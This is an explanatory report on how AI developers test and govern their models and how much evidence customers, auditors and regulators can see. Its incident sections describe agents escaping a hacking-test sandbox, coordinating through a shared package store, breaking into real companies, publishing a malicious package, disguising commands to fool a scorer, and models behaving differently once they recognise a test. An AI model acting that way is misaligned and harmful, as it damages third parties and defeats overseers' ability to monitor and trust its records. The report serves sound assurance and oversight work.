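# How AI developers check their own models, and how much of that checking customers can see

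## What assurance means for an AI model, and who asks for it

AI assurance is the evidence and argument that give someone justified confidence in a claim about an AI model or the company behind it. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses it to cover measuring how a system behaves, evaluating what the measurements imply, and communicating the result to the people who rely on it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train and sell large general-purpose models, do much of the measuring themselves. These developers also decide whether a model is fit to release, and they keep most of the evidence private.

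Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to handle customer complaints. An agent is a model with access to tools, so it can look up an order and issue a refund as well as write a reply. The retailer asks the developer how it tested the model for this sort of work. The developer sends its system card, a document it publishes with each model to describe its tests and safeguards. It also sends a certificate in which an outside firm attests to some of the developer's internal procedures. It declines to share the test questions, the raw results and the internal report on the model's readiness because they are confidential.

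Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is as responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if somebody else designed or supplied the agent. A business that does not check whether its supplier trained the agent properly may break the law, and fines run up to 10% of worldwide turnover. One of the CMA's worked examples is a refund agent that keeps overlooking the shop's extended returns policy. The guidance is for businesses that use agents, but it gives them no right to see a developer's files, so a retailer is liable for the agent even though the developer holds much of the evidence. The retailer can gather some evidence by trying the agent on its own past complaints, and the CMA expects testing before launch and regular human review afterwards.

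### Evaluation, verification, audit, assurance

People use these four words loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them fairly carefully as part of a case for independent audits of AI developers. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would presumably gain business from such audits, but the vocabulary is useful whether or not one agrees with the proposal. The claim "the model answers refund questions correctly" can illustrate how the four words differ.

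To evaluate how well the model answers refund questions, someone might write 500 of them with agreed answers and count how many the model gets right. If it gets 480 right, its measured accuracy is 96%. Someone still has to judge whether 96% is good enough and whether the 500 questions resemble what annoyed customers actually type.

Now suppose the developer prints the 96% in a brochure. Verification means checking whether that statement is true, either by rerunning the questions on the same version of the model or by going through the logs of the original run. The statement has to be specific enough to check, and "answers refund questions correctly" is not. Results shift with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software around the model and the judge who marks the answers, so *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tying any reported failure rate to a versioned description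 of the measurement and not treating it as a property of the model alone. A true statement can also be of little use. If all 500 questions concerned faulty goods, the retailer has learned nothing about how the model handles customers who changed their minds.

An audit is broader. An independent examiner compares the developer's claims and practices with a standard, using records the public cannot see. For the refund claim, an auditor might ask whether the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, whether the developer ran the test four times and published the best run, whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested, and whether anyone had set a pass mark beforehand. The standard matters as much as access to the records. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Brundage and colleagues describe standards for assessing AI as still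 nascent. An auditor can use the developer's own written policies as the standard instead, but a company that promises very little will then pass easily.

Assurance is well-founded confidence in the claim. A developer may have excellent evidence in-house and still give the retailer hardly any assurance, because the retailer never sees the evidence and has no particular reason to believe the developer's summary of it.

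### Strength of conclusion and depth of access

*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains the two levels of assurance available under the international standard ISAE 3000. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the claim is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner does fewer tests or uses smaller samples, and concludes only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. An auditor who reran 50 of the 500 refund questions might give this limited conclusion about the developer's 96%. An auditor who reran all 500, rechecked the marking and inspected the logs might give the positive opinion, though some risk of error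 would remain.

Limited assurance can also mean anything between no assurance and reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can rest on quite different work. ICAEW therefore wants practitioners to describe what they did in plain English. Limited assurance works fairly well for a listed company's half-year accounts, because the auditor already knows the business from the annual audit and double-entry bookkeeping supplies cross-checks. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one person has calculated on a spreadsheet. A developer's internal test results are probably closer to the spreadsheet, because the methods are new and there are no comparable cross-checks. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a longer scale for audits of AI developers, with four AI Assurance Levels.

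What an examiner can conclude depends, too, on what the examiner can reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to a model:

- With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the internals, for example the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it might have produced.
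- White-box access is full access. The tester can inspect the model's internal computations and can train it further to see what abilities emerge.

Black-box access is enough to test much of the refund claim, since anybody can ask refund questions. It gives weaker support to a claim that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge. A developer can help by giving testers a version that does not refuse. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that the tests miss. They treat information about the model and time to work as separate questions. Time is often short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

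Papers use these labels inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues give a model's written reasoning as an example of gray-box access in their glossary, but list it alongside black-box access in their table of audit levels. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical grey-box investigator as an enterprise that deploys somebody else's model and holds its own logs, prompts and records of tool use, but cannot see the model's internals. The retailer already has grey-box access by that definition, but black-box access by the one Charnock and colleagues use. Anyone whose supplier offers "gray-box access" should ask for a list of what that includes.

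### Reliable work and severe risk

The retailer is asking about reliability, meaning whether the model consistently does ordinary work properly. Developers also make claims about severe risk, such as that a model will not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. We can learn almost nothing about one kind of claim from evidence for the other, because a model that passes every weapons test can still refund a customer the wrong amount.

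*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated runs. Robustness means coping with rephrased requests and faulty tools. Predictability means having confidence that matches actual success. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means limiting the damage when something goes wrong.

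Average accuracy hides most of this, as their formula for consistency of outcome shows. They run each task several times, take the share of successful runs *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks. Two refund agents could both score 90% but differ in consistency. One always gets the same nine questions in ten right and the tenth wrong. For each question *p* is either 1 or 0, so its consistency is 1, and the retailer can route the tenth question to its staff. The other agent gets every question right nine times out of ten. Its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and the retailer can't safely leave any question to it.

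Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much faster. Reliability gains were moderate on a simulated customer-service desk, where the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is a concern given the retailer's plans. However, the customer-service result rests on 26 tasks and one software set-up, with a language model judging the violations. It supports testing an agent before using it, but is a poor basis for predicting how often the agent will fail.

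Developers built their formal governance around severe risk instead. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traced the history in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In September 2023, companies began publishing safety frameworks, which are written policies on the severe risks they test for and how they respond. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. The usual concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Lawmakers have also focused on severe risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code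 of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define tiers of systemic risk. Not every framework is limited to severe risk; Cohere's also covers insecure code and illegal discrimination.

There are sensible reasons for this emphasis. A retailer with a bad refund agent can notice the problem, complain and change supplier, whereas people harmed by an engineered pathogen would have no contract with the developer and no chance to test the model in advance. Reliability also depends heavily on what the customer controls, such as the agent's instructions and tools and the returns policy, so a developer can fairly say that it cannot vouch for every use.

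Most customers nonetheless seem to start with ordinary performance. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), according to the consultancy netzstrategen, 74% of organisations rated inaccuracy a relevant risk, up from 60% a year earlier and ahead of cybersecurity at 72%. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reliability was the top development challenge, based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or pilot use. Many of these people are in the retailer's position, since 17 of the 20 teams built on closed-source models and ten named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and engineers may well worry about engineering before anything else. Buyers may still care about severe risk, though it is rarely what keeps their projects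 from working.

### Who asks, and what they have to decide

The retailer is one of several audiences for a developer's evidence. The table lists them by how much of it they usually see, from least to most.

| Audience | What it usually sees | What it must decide |
|---|---|---|
| The public | System cards, safety frameworks, and what researchers learn from the product on sale | Whether to use the product, and whether to press for stricter rules |
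| Business customer | The same, plus contract documents and its own tests and logs | Whether to give the model a particular job, and how much human checking to keep |
| Regulator | What the law compels the developer to report or hand over | Whether the developer has complied, and whether to act |
| Outside evaluator with privileged access | The model, often before release, and some internal documents | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, and how firmly to say so |
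| The developer's board | Internal reports, and the full version of any outside audit | Whether management's judgement about a release is sound |

When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any ordinary user, and only a few had early or privileged access. They recommend that boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive unredacted audit reports, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Insurers and investors also need information about AI models because they have to price the risk. Some insurers, lacking good information, have excluded AI-related harm from their policies altogether.

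The more the agent will do alone, the more evidence the retailer needs. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If a staff member approves each refund, the retailer can accept fairly limited evidence from the developer. If the agent issues refunds without approval, the retailer needs to know which requests it gets wrong, how often, and how much those errors cost.

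## How developers test a model before and after release

Suppose the developer behind the retailer's refund agent has trained a new model to replace the one on sale. It starts testing the model well before release and continues while customers use it. Developers organise testing differently, but it usually includes the seven steps in this table. The records from these steps matter because auditors, regulators and customers later ask for them.

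| Step | What the developer does | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Picks the tasks, the scoring rules and the pass mark | Dated test plan, scoring rubric, reasons for the choice of tasks |
| Drawing out the best performance | Gives the model good instructions, tools and several attempts | Exact prompts, software, settings, number of attempts |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Compares results with the thresholds in its safety framework | Full transcripts, scores, experts' judgements |
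| Testing safeguards | Tries to get past refusals and filters | Attacks tried, attacks that worked, version of each filter |
| Comparing with the previous version | Runs both models on the same tasks | Task-by-task results for both models |
| Staged release | Gives the model to a small share of users first | Log of which users got which version, and of any reversal |
| Monitoring in use | Watches for errors, complaints and misuse | Alerts, complaints, incident reports, decisions taken |

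Choosing what to measure is difficult because a test can miss the ability it is meant to assess. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of a biology test that is meant to show whether a model could help make a weapon, but may only measure microbiology knowledge. Similarly, asking the refund agent about the returns policy tests whether it can state the policy, but reveals little about whether it will send the right amount to the right card. If the developer writes down its pass mark before seeing any results, an auditor can later confirm that the developer didn't choose the mark to suit the scores.

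Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In tests for dangerous capabilities, they want to see the most a model can do, so they often remove its protections. OpenAI (2026) runs its cybersecurity tests without the filters that block high-risk requests in its products. The results apply to the model without these protections and can differ greatly from what a customer would see. In one test of how readily models break into computer infrastructure, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold once it added ChatGPT's instructions and software.

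If the model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. Testers act as attackers, rephrasing forbidden requests until one gets through. They also need to count the legitimate requests that a filter blocks, since a filter that is too strict might block a question about a faulty kitchen knife. The developer then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

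In a staged release, the developer sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for trouble, and switches back if it finds any. This limits the damage from problems the tests missed. Some problems emerge only with wide use. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after users found it excessively flattering. Experience after release also provides evidence about severe risk. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. METR agreed that catastrophe was very unlikely, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

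### How much a score can support

Suppose the new model completes 470 of 500 refund tasks correctly, a pass rate of 94%. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different pass rate. The usual estimate of that variation is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. In this example, the standard error is about 1.06 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, about two points either way, so the true rate plausibly lies between 92% and 96%.

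The old model scored 92%, or 460 out of 500. If the developer tested the two models on different sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about three points, so the apparent two-point improvement could easily be luck. Using the same tasks for both is better because the developer can then see where their results differ. If the new model fixes 12 of the old one's failures and introduces 2 of its own, the two-point gain has a margin of error of about one and a half points, so it is probably real. If it instead fixes 30 failures and introduces 20, the gain is still two points, but the margin grows to nearly three, and 20 kinds of request that used to work for the retailer no longer do. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so the task-by-task results are worth asking for.

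A difference in test results that is small enough to be noise may still be real. In September 2026 Anthropic described choosing between two versions of its Claude Mythos 5 model. It had trained one partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned its reward only by accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

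A perfect score can also mislead. Suppose testers try 300 times to trick the agent into refunding a stranger, and every attempt fails. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. A retailer that gets 10,000 such requests a month could still be making 100 bad refunds. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials. Even this assumes that the trials resemble the requests the agent will meet. They may not, because a fraudster who finds a phrasing that works will keep using it.

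An agent's chance of succeeding every time falls faster with repetition than most people expect. If an agent does a task correctly 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time on each attempt. The same agent would score almost 100% if the testers gave it eight attempts at each task and counted any success. Counting any success is sensible for a hacking test, because a hacker can try again. An agent handling a customer's refund gets one attempt, so a retailer needs to know whether the developer required every attempt to succeed or only one.

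This arithmetic doesn't help if the model has already seen the answers. Test questions circulate online and end up in training data, and a model with internet access can look for solutions during the test. OpenAI reports that most of the cheating it found in the training of some recent models involved answers on public websites or in the version history of the software the models were working on. A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because using five thousand leaked questions only narrows the interval around a wrong score. New questions do help, and so would the retailer's own past complaints if it has never published them.

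### Three faults in Claude, August 2025

A good test result can also go out of date, because customers use a model together with its instructions, filters and servers, and the developer may change any of these after the test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one such case in unusual detail. Three faults in the systems around the models made some of Claude's answers worse, even though the company had not changed the models themselves.

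The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long documents. A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to return to it. As a result, some customers had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

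Deployments on August 25 and 26 introduced two more faults. One was an incorrect setting that occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the reply.

The other fault affected how Claude picks its next word. The model gives each candidate a probability, and the software chooses among the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and produced different results for which word that was. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, and the shortcut now sometimes returned completely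 wrong results. The errors depended on factors such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Some faults may also have been too rare to show up in the scores. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about four questions in a 500-question test. Even if Claude got all four wrong, its score would drop by less than one point, well within the two-point margin of error. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read when they tried to reproduce the problem.

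Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did and began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the company's status page on September 9, where Anthropic told customers that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact growing from August 29. That may well be right as an average over the month, but it didn't tell customers that the figure had reached 16%. Anthropic published the numbers in its postmortem, which the status notice for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), linked to on September 17.

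How much the faults affected a retailer would have depended on where it bought access. On Amazon's cloud service the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults did not affect either service. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which should catch this sort of fault sooner. It also says it never lowers quality to cope with heavy demand, though a customer would find that very hard to check from outside.

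### Tests that reached real systems, 2026

The faults in Claude arose after testing, but in 2026 the tests themselves caused harm. Several developers were measuring how well their models could hack, using "capture-the-flag" exercises or similar challenges. In capture-the-flag, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises are supposed to run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

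Outsiders first learned of the problem on July 16, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a sandbox during a hacking test called ExploitGym.

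In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research reconstructed much of what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and while looking for a way to cheat, they discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined in, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

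OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Its technical report gives the dates:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
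- On July 5, after the package store had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and blocked the routes they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.
- On July 8, agents began reaching the internet by a different route. They were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13.
- On July 19, three days after Hugging Face went public, another alert prompted the investigation that connected the two events.

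The monitoring tools worked reasonably well. The failure was mostly in how people handled the alerts, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. OpenAI first said publicly that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was accurate but left out that staff had been seeing warning signs since May.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and worked on ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but it should still worry auditors because transcripts are among the main records that testing leaves. An auditor would want to compare them with network logs that the agents couldn't alter.

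After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models did not need to escape their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company running it, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access.

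In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into a company's web application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

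Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had previously relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the sandbox, and had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of runs, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

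Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on the models' own account of what they believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The correction was to Anthropic's disadvantage, which is some reason to trust it, but outsiders had only the milder July explanation for about a month, until Anthropic published preliminary findings of both problems on August 31.

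Pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and that contained both signs that it was real and signs that it was simulated. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. When later tested on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

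More cases followed. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in one of the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The next day Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. A news report quoted by Willison (2026) says Irregular ran the test in which this happened and was also involved in the incidents at the other three developers. If so, a testing company's mistakes may affect several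 of the developers that use it.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knew about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Both want licensed outside verifiers, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes them. Their claim about disclosure fits Anthropic's case well, since the victims Anthropic reached had detected nothing. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published first. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have identified the source on its own.

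### Models that recognise a test

Testers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." They usually worry that a model will behave well while it thinks it is being watched and worse afterwards. Anthropic's incidents show a different danger, which is that a model may do things it would otherwise avoid if it mistakes real companies for part of an exercise.

Both possibilities make it hard to say whether newer models have improved. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The margin of error is about seven points, so the two newer models are indistinguishable from each other but clearly better than Mythos 5 in this test. But whenever the newer models did harm, they had first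 written, correctly, that the environment was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models do better because their training has improved or because they recognize the test. More runs of the same simulation would narrow the margin of error but would not resolve this disagreement. Records of how the models behave in real work would be better evidence, but the developer and its customers hold most of them.

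## Who approves a release, and who checks that the rules were followed

Test results rarely settle whether a model is fit to sell, so someone at the developer has to weigh them and decide. The safety frameworks describe who does this for severe risks. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff assess the model and write up their findings, a few senior people decide, and the board mostly supervises.

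| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | In-house experts, who draft a risk report | Staff who write a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body within the company |
| Who can overrule | The board | The policy covers only one case, in which the board and an independent trust must approve | Unclear from the framework |
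| What they write down | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a justification for accepting the risk | A risk report every three to six months, with colleagues' criticisms | The safety case |

Developers publish much less about who decides when the worry is ordinary quality, such as an agent that refunds the wrong amount.

### OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI had built the model behind the retailer's refund agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Before release, staff run automated tests with cut-off scores they set in advance, and put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the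 threshold that OpenAI calls High, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protection works. The group then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so a few employees can't block a release indefinitely by never reaching a conclusion. But the one-year terms give members who want to be reappointed some reason not to oppose leadership.

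The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. The committee can act only on problems it learns about, and OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes" but does not list the decisions that management must bring to it.

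OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, requires staff to document why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. An auditor could later check whether any of those conditions had arisen. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the process. This framework counts harm as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The losses from an agent that overpaid every one of the retailer's customers would fall far below both thresholds.

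In August 2026 OpenAI suspected that a new model, Astra, had reached Critical, the company's top level for hacking. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the framework contains none for that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra and its largest training run, and began rewriting the framework. OpenAI also made closer monitoring compulsory in part of the training of its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing. It had no such monitoring on the model that attacked Hugging Face because, in Constantin's summary of the chief scientist's account, the company "underestimated what it could do".

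On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, still under the existing framework, and set out stronger safeguards. The rule about halting evidently had some effect, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it, and decided what would be enough to continue.

In the week that OpenAI announced the rewrite, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Judging by *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two accounts still agree that separate leaders handle subjects such as biology and hacking. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin had originally written that no single team now has an overall view, and a shared boss only partly addresses that concern. The Hugging Face attack involved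 cheating and unplanned cooperation as well as hacking, so specialists in any one subject could have missed part of it.

### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, in-house experts write a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all models in public use at the time and some that only employees use. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after making these decisions. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

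Anthropic does not write a risk report for each new model. If the retailer's new model came out between two reports, outsiders would get its system card. They would also get a separate risk analysis if Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed.

The board and the Trust must approve a risk report in one case, when Anthropic, in deciding to go ahead, gives a "major role" to the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already available. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve such a report by themselves. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, says the requirement applies when a decision is based "partly" on such an argument, which sounds like a lower bar. The policy does not specify who decides how large a role the argument played. Presumably the chief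 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do, even though the clause limits their own authority.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives complaints that Anthropic has broken it. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, and California law gives some whistleblowers separate protection. At least 200 employees receive each risk report in full. Until July, all staff with regular clearance did, but 200 readers are still a useful check because any of them might notice if the public version was misleading.

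About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess results, so a company could pass because the right people approved a report on time, even if they were wrong about the risk.

Anthropic (2026) lists some of its lapses on its policy page. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic's explanation, that rushing made the tests worse, is plausible, but the same conduct would have led to fewer breaches under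 the new policy.

The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The change took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting round its filters than by stealing it. That may well be right, but the policy doesn't constrain Anthropic much if the company can change a standard a week before it has to meet it.

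### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A governance body within the company must accept the safety case before general release. Version 3.0 extended these reviews to some large-scale uses inside Google, where a model could do damage before any customer had access to it.

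It is less clear who makes the decision. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, gave three examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a warning sign, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. It did not specify which body would handle a given model or what would happen if they disagreed.

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as OpenAI's, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy a model. Microsoft adds a different kind of check by placing the framework under its ordinary corporate governance, which includes independent internal audit. In principle, this lets people who had no part in the tests or the decision examine both.

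### The three lines model and internal audit

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, explains their place in a company with its three lines model:

- The first line does the work and manages the risks that come with it. At an AI developer, this includes the people who train, test and sell models.
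- The second line oversees risk. Its members set rules, give advice and challenge the people doing the work.
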